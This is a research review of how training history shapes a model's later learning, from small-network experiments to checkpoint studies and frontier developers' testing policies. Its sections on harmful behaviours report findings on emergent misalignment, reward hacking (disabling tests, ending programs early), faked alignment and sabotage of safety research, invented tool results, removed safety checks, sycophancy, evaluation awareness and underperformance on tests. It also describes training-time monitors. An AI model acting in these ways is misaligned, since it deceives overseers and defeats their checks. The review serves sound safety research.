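In a historical difference experiment, populations evolve separately and then share an environment. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) reports an equivalent experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Two networks started with identical weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, while the other trained in the opposite order. Both then trained on identical batches containing all ten digits.

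In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and both were 97 percent or higher. But the networks disagreed on about 3 percent of images, and their internal activity differed by 0.139 on a scale where zero means a perfect match. Mutlu continued the shared training for 50,000 steps in five pairs, and the difference did not shrink. It also appeared when the two tasks were upright and rotated digits, so it did not depend on each task containing different digits.

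Both networks contained nearly the same information about the digits. When Mutlu froze them and trained a new output layer on each with 500 examples of each digit, the average accuracies differed by 0.09 points. With 50 examples of each digit, the gap was 0.58 points, so history may have slightly affected how easily a new layer could use the information.

The experiment does not establish that task order caused the lasting difference. In every pair, the two networks learned the tasks in opposite orders, and Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that two networks with the same task order could also diverge after a tiny disturbance. Pairs with the same task order but different batches would show how much of the 0.139 to expect even without reversing the order.

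Order had a much larger effect in an experiment with a language model. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved the answers that a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights produced during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They trained three fresh copies of the starting model to imitate those answers, both right and wrong. The copy that received the answers in their original order closely followed the progress of the reinforcement-learning run. The copy that received them in reverse rose from about 57 to 70 percent on a mathematics test within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57 percent as it reached the earliest answers. The copy that received them in shuffled batches levelled off below the reinforcement-learning run.

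This dependence on order mostly reflects what the model trained on last. A fresh copy trained repeatedly on only the final batch came within one percentage point of the first model's final performance on each of three tests. The first model had needed the earlier steps to find the answers in that batch, but a fresh copy could learn from them without those steps. Growth on citrate was different, because the mutation that switched on the transporter harmed bacteria that lacked the right earlier changes.

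When Sheng and colleagues replayed reinforcement learning by applying the original update rule to saved answers, the model's score fell to nearly zero by step 100. Once the new model differs even slightly from the one that produced the answers, part of the update rule pushes the two further apart. Unless the replay is exact, it is safer to have the model produce new answers, as Feng and colleagues did.

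### Similar checkpoints, different responses

Truong's short continuations measured how much a brief rise in weight decay changed the test loss from each checkpoint, much as Woods and colleagues measured how much fitness different bacterial clones could gain. Because he repeated each continuation, he could separate lasting differences between checkpoints from chance differences between continuations:

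ρ = variance between checkpoints / (variance between checkpoints + variance between continuations)

After 500 steps, Truong found a variance of 0.1334 between checkpoints and 0.00945 between continuations of the same checkpoint, which gives a ρ of 0.93. He measured the response as the change in the base-10 logarithm of the loss, so one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 in the loss between checkpoints and 1.25 between continuations. The calculation adjusted for coarse differences in training loss and the overall size of the weights, so checkpoints that looked roughly alike on those measures still responded differently. By 1,000 steps ρ had fallen to 0.59, and by 2,000 to 0.53, because chance differences between continuations grew much faster than the differences between checkpoints.

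Truong then looked for signs of the response inside the network by computing fifteen descriptors from its weights, internal activity and gradients. Within a run, these helped predict which checkpoints would respond more strongly than that run's average, though they explained at most 17.5 percent of the variation.

Comparing checkpoints from different runs was harder. For each checkpoint, Truong tried to pick the one in another run that would respond most similarly. Adding the descriptors to simple measures of loss and weight size brought the responses of the chosen pairs 16 percent closer together. As a placebo, he took the part of the descriptors that the simple measures could not predict and shuffled it between runs. Thirty of 100 placebos did at least as well as the real descriptors, so the improvement may not have come from any extra information in the descriptors. The test could have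 missed a weak signal, because the only artificial signal it reliably detected was nearly eight times as strong as the descriptors' own.

A warning sign calibrated on one training run may therefore mean something else on the next. Howe's alarm for copying did work on new runs, but he knew in advance which skill to expect and which attention head would precede it.

A record of the model's training might also help predict its future learning. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, trained small networks on different sequences of tasks, then on a common task. They copied each network at several checkpoints, trained each copy on a new task for 100 updates and recorded how much its loss fell. They then tried to predict that improvement from 748 measurements of the checkpoint, with and without a summary of the training history.

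The researchers first checked that the method could detect a hidden difference. In these networks, multiplying all the weights leading into a neuron by a positive number and dividing those leading out of it by the same number doesn't change any output. The researchers did this to a quarter of the neurons in each hidden layer. The networks still gave the same answers to every possible input, so no test of what they could already do would have revealed the difference, but they learned the new task differently. The effect grew with the size of the change.

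Prediction error rose by 21.4 percent when the researchers included the history, with a 90 percent interval from a 91.9 percent increase to an 8.1 percent reduction. They had required a reduction of at least 10 percent. A simpler summary of the history made almost no difference. The test used only six histories, and Hofmann and Mäder estimate that reliably detecting a 10 percent improvement would take about 200 or more.

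In a second experiment, they predicted the final error of 1,560 training runs that lasted up to 240 epochs. After 12 epochs, forecasts from a model that used each run's history had 30 percent less error than forecasts that assumed the current error would not change. By epoch 48, the model had no clear advantage. Both results fit the earlier argument that the past adds nothing once the full present state is known. A record of training seems most useful while current measurements are a poor guide to the outcome.

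### Potential for arithmetic

No published experiment seems to have replayed a language model's pretraining to measure its potential for a named capability or a harmful trait. In the nearest experiment, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*) took 37 checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights and trained each one with reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems for 500 steps. They then tested each resulting model on 200 other problems.

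Two checkpoints, taken 462 billion and 839 billion tokens into pretraining, both scored 3.5 percent. Researchers then trained them further by rewarding correct answers. Four runs from the earlier checkpoint ended between 3.5 and 8.5 percent, while four from the later one ended between 16.5 and 55 percent. The later checkpoint was much easier to improve, which the initial scores did not show.

Mao and colleagues also define the probability that a run will end at or above a target score, which is the potential for that score under the new training. Their published results give a rough estimate for a target of 50 percent:

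| Pretraining before the restart (billions of tokens) | Score before the new training | Runs that ended at 50 percent or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 462 | 0 to 3.5% | 0 of 12 |
| 839 to 1,888 | 2 to 6.5% | 7 of 20 |
| 2,098 to 2,937 | 1 to 9% | 19 of 20 |
| 3,020 to 3,440 | 2.5 to 6.5% | 4 of 12 |
| 3,532 to 3,896 | 1.5 to 5% | 35 of 36 |

The share of successful runs rose from zero to nearly all while the original score stayed below 10 percent. The share also fell for a time late in pretraining. Part of that dip may be chance, because grouping the checkpoints by their results exaggerates it and every checkpoint used the same four seeds, but the overall rise is much too large to be due to chance.

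These figures show how easily the new training could bring out the skill. They do not give the probability that pretraining would have produced it, because the new training concentrated on arithmetic and rewarded correct answers. If 500 steps count as light training, the later checkpoints already had the capability, and an ordinary test had missed it.

To find out how much the model was learning from the rewards, Mao and colleagues also assigned rewards at random, so that they contained no information about which answers were correct. None of the 200 runs from pretraining checkpoints reached 50 percent with random rewards. But four of eight runs did from a checkpoint just 5 billion tokens into the next stage, whose training data included similar mathematics problems. Results from later checkpoints in that stage were less consistent. In total, 15 of the 96 runs from that stage reached 50 percent.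 All 15 scored below 50 percent when the answer also had to be in the requested format, so the score depended partly on how the researchers extracted the answers.

The starting weights mattered even when the new training was identical. The researchers trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first checkpoint from the next stage on the same saved answers, with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the later one gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9.

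Readiness for one skill was also a poor predictor of readiness for another. At 462 billion tokens, arithmetic barely improved, but two runs reached about 97 percent on questions that required looking up and combining invented facts in the prompt.

### From small networks to large ones

Apart from Sheng's and Mao's experiments, most of these results come from image classifiers or networks built for a single simple task. Experiments on small networks can show that something is possible, such as two models with equal scores responding differently to training, and Mao and colleagues found an example of this in a model with 7 billion weights. The specific figures are much less likely to hold for other networks. Even among Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers that were unstable at the start, some became stable 1.5 percent of the way through training and others as late as 20 percent.

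Longer pretraining can even have opposite effects in different models. In Kwok and colleagues' small image networks, it made fine-tuning less sensitive to disturbance. But on two of five language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining was the most sensitive, and longer pretraining could also make OLMo more sensitive when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The distance between two networks' weights correlated closely with the rise in loss between them for image classifiers trained from scratch, but had little or no relation to it for fine-tuned language models.

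Timing can also differ between language models of the same size. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both have 7 billion weights, but Mao and colleagues saw large gains from random rewards later in the second stage in OLMo 3 than in OLMo 2. In SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion weights, random rewards had little effect at any of the four checkpoints they tested, although rewarding correct answers worked well.

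## When harmful behaviours have appeared during training

Researchers have tracked a few harmful behaviours across training checkpoints, as well as harmless skills such as copying and arithmetic. Most of the harmful behaviours are dispositions, meaning that the model could already produce the harmful answer and training changed how likely it was to do so. A disposition may appear and disappear more easily than a capability because the model has less to learn.

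### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the most striking figure, a 20 percent rate of misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

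Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They looked for a cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature responded strongly to speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activity made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed such answers.

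So the original GPT-4o already had most of what it needed to behave this way, and fine-tuning made the behaviour more likely. Wang and colleagues think the model learned such characters during pretraining, but they did not test earlier checkpoints to find out when. The change was also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on 120 examples of secure code, the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent.

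*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence of preparation. A model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. The researchers also varied the learning schedule to try to push training towards a better-behaved solution, but found no run that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They therefore found little sign of contingency, at least for this kind of change to training.

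### Late in some runs and absent from others

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how reliably the effect appears. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and matching copies on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They counted a run as misaligned if the insecure copy scored significantly worse than the secure one.

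Seven of the 12 models showed no significant effect with either seed. For the other five, the table gives the last checkpoint before the effect became significant, in runs of about 40 steps:

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) | Step 8 | Step 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | Step 24 | Step 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | No significant effect | Step 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No significant effect | Step 28 |
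| Qwen3-30B-Base | No significant effect | Step 32 |

The seed seems to affect both whether misalignment appears and when, though two seeds are too few to say how much. The first seed's result was not statistically significant, but that does not rule out a change. With that seed, the insecure copy of Llama-3.1-70B still scored about one point worse than the secure copy, compared with two points for the second seed.

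By the checkpoints in the table, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training past the point where the task is learned, and that stopping early usually avoids it. How well stopping early works depends heavily on the data. When they fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, after learning an average of only 39 percent of the task.

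These runs are too short, and the checkpoints too far apart, to show whether the change was abrupt. In DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment worsened sharply after step 8, but the tests were about five steps apart, so even a change that was complete by the next test could have a relative width of 0.6. The step at which a difference becomes statistically significant also depends on the number of answers, because a larger test would detect a gradual decline sooner.

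### The search for a transition inside the model

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the moment of change in a simpler setting and experimented with models as small as half a billion weights. According to Wang and colleagues, models with 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while 99 percent of their answers remained coherent.

To make the internal change easy to follow, Turner's team froze the model's weights and trained only a small addition called a rank-1 adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapted version is

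W + s b aᵀ

where a and b are the two vectors being trained and s is a fixed number. The adapter detects one direction in the model's activity, a, and responds by adding another, b. To find sharp turns, researchers compare the vector at step t with itself five steps earlier and five steps later:

cosine of the angle between (b₍t−5₎ − b₍t₎) and (b₍t+5₎ − b₍t₎)

If the vector is moving in a straight line, this equals −1. If it reverses completely, it equals +1.

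According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner's team found that the model learned the direction responsible for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The paper also describes related work by Arnold and Lörch, who found that behaviour changed well after the size of the gradient had peaked. If that order held generally, the peak could serve as a warning of the change.

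Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice, and the pattern did not hold. The adapter turned sharply near step 200, but the turn did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. When they realigned the model and then misaligned it again, the sharp turn did not recur. The timing comparison is loose, because the turn comes from a run with a rank-1 adapter and the misalignment scores come from a run with larger adapters. Still, a signal that disappears when the same training is repeated would be an unreliable warning of misalignment.

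Rao and colleagues also nearly reported a case of history dependence. After the model had trained on safe financial advice, training on risky advice no longer misaligned it, as if the earlier training had protected it. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the risky advice could misalign the model again.

Even a reliable internal signal might work for only one kind of training data. Earlier work had suggested that different harmful datasets push a model in similar internal directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that this was true of advice and general chat datasets, but that the directions from code datasets had little in common with the directions from those datasets. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on different data made that model more misaligned.

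Wang and colleagues' persona feature is more promising as a warning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data, and the feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the data was bad. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. But each mixture produced a separate model, so this does not show that the feature rises before the behaviour within a single run. Mixtures can also have less predictable effects. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful data with little effect alone can matter once other data is added.

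### Misalignment after learning to cheat

In the experiments above, researchers gave the models bad examples to imitate. Emergent misalignment can also arise in reinforcement learning, where a model can discover bad behaviour by itself. For instance, if a programming task rewards any answer that passes the tests, the model may learn to disable the tests, which is called reward hacking.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that they could cheat on. The models that learned to cheat became misaligned more broadly. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy was to describe cheating as acceptable in the training instructions. Models trained this way still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned.

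In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They trained five copies per condition for 24 steps and measured misalignment with ten scores, including one for whether the model would frame a colleague for misconduct.

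Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, and copies that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. That alone would not prove that cheating was the cause, but the researchers also tested two interventions. Misalignment stayed low both when they fixed the tests so that cheating did not work and when they left the flaws in place but told the model that cheating was acceptable. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the model learned to cheat, as well as on the cheating itself. However, Jose and Stastny mention another replication, on different open models, in which instructions permitting cheating had no measurable benefit.

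They also tried to change the outcome by training the model, before reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to expose flaws. The model came to speak favourably of cheating, even when challenged. It then learned to cheat sooner and more reliably, and became more misaligned than models that had not read the documents. The four runs with the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five ordinary runs, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.008).

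Here, an engineered change early in training raised the potential for a later behaviour, but tests of the model's stated views suggested the opposite. Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model worse on one of the ten scores. The result held when that score was excluded (p = 0.016).

Misalignment in these runs levelled off once nearly every answer was a cheat. The training method compares each answer with others to the same question:

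advantage = reward for this answer − average reward for the group

If every answer in the group cheats successfully, every advantage is zero and the model stops changing. The harmful generalization therefore happened during the switch to cheating, and a checkpoint saved later would not have captured that change.

Wang and colleagues examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80 percent of programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but during reinforcement learning it became more likely to invent results from tools it did not have and to remove safety checks that interfered with its task.

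### When cheating takes over

Predicting when a model will start to cheat is difficult. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming tasks, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights. It defined the onset of cheating as the first training step at which the model cheated in at least half of its answers. The onset varied considerably between runs with the same recipe, and a model that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach that point.

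Some of this variation is expected, because reinforcement learning can reward a cheat only if the model happens to produce one. Suppose a model cheats in one answer out of 10,000 and writes 250 answers per step, about the average in these experiments. After 50 steps, there is still a 29 percent chance that it has never cheated. Once it does, the reward makes cheating more likely, which leads to more cheating and more reward. Page's urn behaves similarly when each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour.

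Deng and colleagues built a simulator around this feedback. For each task, it keeps the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, cheat or do something else. It draws answers at random, then updates the probabilities by roughly

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

where α and β depend on the answers drawn and include effects of one task on another. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the typical onset for eight new recipes on the larger one. Its average error was 11.3 percent. Estimates from five real runs of each new recipe were off by 23.5 percent, which shows how much the timing varies by chance.

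The order of the training tasks also affected cheating, which got worse when training moved from easy tasks to hard ones. The researchers searched for better orders in the simulator and found some that delayed the onset of cheating by 96.6 percent. This is path dependence in Desjardins's sense, because the same tasks in a different order changed when cheating took over. It does not show that a model trained for longer would have avoided cheating altogether.

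An earlier stage of training can also make a model more likely to cheat later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that a model could learn to cheat when only 1 percent of its supervised fine-tuning examples contained cheating. The behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it to other kinds of task. The arithmetic above may explain why so few examples are enough. If they raise the rate of cheating from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of at least one cheat in a training step of 250 answers rises from 2.5 to 92 percent.

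### How sycophancy develops

Researchers have followed sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion without new evidence, from early pretraining to the finished model. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages (each one model's path from pretraining to release) in ten model families.

They gave each checkpoint a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Their main measure was

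yielding = rate of changed verdicts after disagreement − rate after a neutral remark

The neutral remark matters because models often change their answers without any pressure. OLMo-3 7B did so 46 percent of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage.

In most lineages, the model already yielded before fine-tuning began, but the timing differed:

- **K2-Horizon 3.7B** yielded at the first checkpoint tested, with no lasting trend through the rest of pretraining.
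- **OLMo-3 7B** rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when its developers added data containing instructions.
- **Apertus 8B** stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning.

The jump in OLMo-3 was abrupt compared with the long pretraining before it, but it coincided with a deliberate change in the data, and nothing suggests hidden preparation. Later training increased yielding in some models and reduced it in others, by a median of 0.11.

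The pattern of which questions a model yields on formed much later. Huang and Cai tried to predict the finished model's pattern from each earlier checkpoint. They first accounted for how the checkpoint behaved without pressure, then measured how much of the remaining prediction error its own pattern of yielding removed. In the three lineages they examined most closely, pretraining checkpoints removed at most 15 percent. For the two main versions of OLMo-3 7B, the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning removed 53 and 89 percent, and those after preference training on pairs of better and worse answers removed 92 and 91 percent.

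Models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained base resemble populations that share an ancestor but evolve separately. For Tülu-3 8B, its checkpoint after preference training removed 85 percent of the error, while another model from the same base removed only 19 percent. In the peanut story, disagreement raised one fine-tuned model's chance of changing its verdict from 12 to 94 percent, but another's only from 49 to 60 percent.

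There were exceptions. When developers skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to OLMo-3's base model, the base model predicted between 33 and 94 percent. In general, though, testing the pretrained model would have shown that it yields, but not where the finished model would.

The study cannot show how much of this is due to chance, because it does not compare runs that differ only in their random seed. Models from the same base also differed in their data and training methods.

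### The timing of dangerous capabilities

Much less is public about when dangerous capabilities appear during training. The main published figures on cyberattacks and biology compare finished models rather than checkpoints from a single run, so they don't show when during training a skill appeared.

The largest recent jump was in hacking. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the experiment. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "step-change".

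An attack of this kind fails if any one of its steps fails, so all-or-nothing scoring may explain part of the jump. Anthropic recorded partial success in 29 further attempts by Mythos Preview, in which the model gained control of some of the processor's working memory. Scoring earlier checkpoints for partial success could show whether the separate steps had improved gradually.

Across many models, progress looks steadier but is speeding up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends, but leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend.

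The result also depends on how much computation the model may use during the test. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated attacks of up to 32 steps. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation, with no sign of levelling off. A checkpoint that fails a test with little computation might therefore pass with more, which would make the skill seem to appear earlier in training.

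AISI reports that leading models have far surpassed experts on its biology questions. The experts, who had doctorates or similar experience, scored 38 percent. AISI adds that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful in the laboratory as a trained researcher, but that models have also become considerably better at writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting them.

A dangerous capability can be hard to separate from the disposition to use it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers continued reinforcement learning on a nearly finished checkpoint of the open model gpt-oss-120b, adding a web browser and biology data from experts. Its biology scores rose, partly because it stopped refusing harmful requests and partly because it became more capable. A developer who saw only the scores could have mistaken the loss of refusals for a new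 skill. Testing a version of each checkpoint that no longer refuses would make it easier to tell when the capability itself appeared.

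## Checking for dangerous capabilities while a model is being trained

Leading developers do most of their testing for dangerous capabilities when a model is finished or nearly finished. Their first safety policies called for more regular testing, with a new round whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the factor at two, and Anthropic's first policy set it at four. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for six.

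Even rules like these leave long gaps within a single run. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so if a developer tests the finished model and tests at every m-fold increase before that, the last test before the end comes 1/m of the way through. The share of the run after that test is

1 − 1/m

which is half the run for a factor of two, 75 percent for four and 83 percent for six. The rules work better for comparing successive models than for watching one model train.

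### The current rules

Anthropic originally called for a safety margin as well, a sixfold buffer between its current model and the dangerous level, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval, so a model that only just passed one round of tests should still have been below the threshold at the next. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise one. It also lengthened the testing interval for improvements made after pretraining from three months to six, because quarterly rounds had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

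The current policy, in force since July 2026, sets no compute-based testing interval and no numerical margin. Instead, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also publishes one within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Risks from biological and chemical weapons don't trigger an analysis for internal models, presumably because the main worry with those weapons is what outsiders could do with the model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research group on AI governance, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

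Anthropic saves intermediate checkpoints, which it calls snapshots. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the results of safety tests on the final snapshot, unless it states otherwise. Outside testers sometimes see an earlier one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates leading models, recorded its observations on a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release. That gives useful notice ahead of the release, but a single snapshot cannot show when an ability appeared.

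Developers also compare a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the finding that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than the earlier Claude Fable 5. This comparison is reasonable if dangerous skills increase with general ability, but less reassuring if those skills depend on the details of a particular training run, because a weaker model could then have a skill that a stronger one lacks.

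OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, so OpenAI has to find out before development ends whether a model is Critical. The company uses automated tests that it can run often, alongside slower studies by experts. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests new frontier models and updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

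The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the developer defines, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. OpenAI publicly summarizes how it follows the code in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold interval in the February 2025 version of its framework, which promises regular testing instead. The framework keeps a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. Staff set an alert threshold low enough that a model should trigger it before reaching a dangerous level, even with the wait between rounds of tests. If progress speeds up, they can test more often or lower the threshold.

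OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, a few days of evaluations on Astra, an unfinished model, left the company unable to rule out Critical hacking ability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI changed how it trained Astra in response, pausing any work on it that did not meet stricter security rules.

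OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. It attributed the slowdown both to Astra and to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. The episode shows that a developer can act on a warning during development. Neither announcement states when Astra acquired the ability, so the warning may have come soon after the ability appeared or long after.

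### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-funded team developing a new weapon could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

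In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the same model is on general sale as Claude Fable 5.2, with stronger safeguards. The evidence included an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report for any model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still overestimated how new its ideas were.

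In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these results and agrees with the decision, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher score would have crossed the threshold. He also expects a future model to bring a step change, perhaps because someone finds a way around current models' weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

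His doubt is well founded, because the exercise measures what teams can do with a finished model and includes no forecast. The scores may also give little warning of a sudden improvement. If one serious error makes a plan unworkable, feasibility could stay low while everything else improves, then jump when the last common error disappears, as exact-match scores do. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days suggests that some parts of the work were improving while feasibility remained low. Scoring the parts separately would help, but no test of the model alone can account for better tools or techniques invented after its release.

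An exercise like this is also too slow to repeat throughout training. Its 32 participants seem to have had up to 16 hours each for the tasks. If they all used the full time, one round took 512 person-hours, not counting grading.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and dispositions "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" between models in many benchmark scores.

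Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research works differently, because the company counts expected as well as observed progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that Mythos 5.2 itself probably did not meet the threshold.

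The forecast may still have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The threshold concerns the pace of research across the whole company, which is hard to measure, so the disagreement is not evidence of a sudden new skill. A similar forward-looking rule for biology would partly answer Mowshowitz if Anthropic had a way to make the forecast.

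### What different checks can detect

A test of present performance detects a capability that already exists. Before Anthropic concludes that a model lacks a capability, it can test a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. The tasks also have to be hard enough to reveal the limits of the model's abilities. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit.

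A model might also deliberately perform badly because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, highlights a result from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it thought it was being tested and that this influenced something it did. The audit was about behaviour, so this result casts more doubt on tests of how a model tends to behave than on tests of what it can do. Anthropic found no cases of deliberate underperformance when it monitored the previous version, Mythos 5.1.

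High scores can also be misleading. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with dangerous skill at manipulating people. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets.

An internal measure may give earlier warning by showing that a known component of a skill is forming. This requires knowing the mechanism behind the skill, and researchers have found such measures mainly for simple skills such as copying. The component may also form for some other purpose, as it did in the networks that produced Howe's false alarms.

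OpenAI now inspects models' internal activity during training to detect dangerous behaviour. Its detectors check every token a model produces and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. The detectors can catch a model misusing a skill, but they are not designed to show that it is about to acquire one. OpenAI estimates that the whole monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computation it monitors. False alarms can also disrupt work, because when the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

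Fine-tuning offers a third approach, because researchers can measure how much extra training a model needs before it shows the skill.

| Check | Meaning of a positive result | What it can miss | Common cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of present performance | The model has the skill now | A skill that is about to appear, or that the model withholds | The test is too easy or measures something else |
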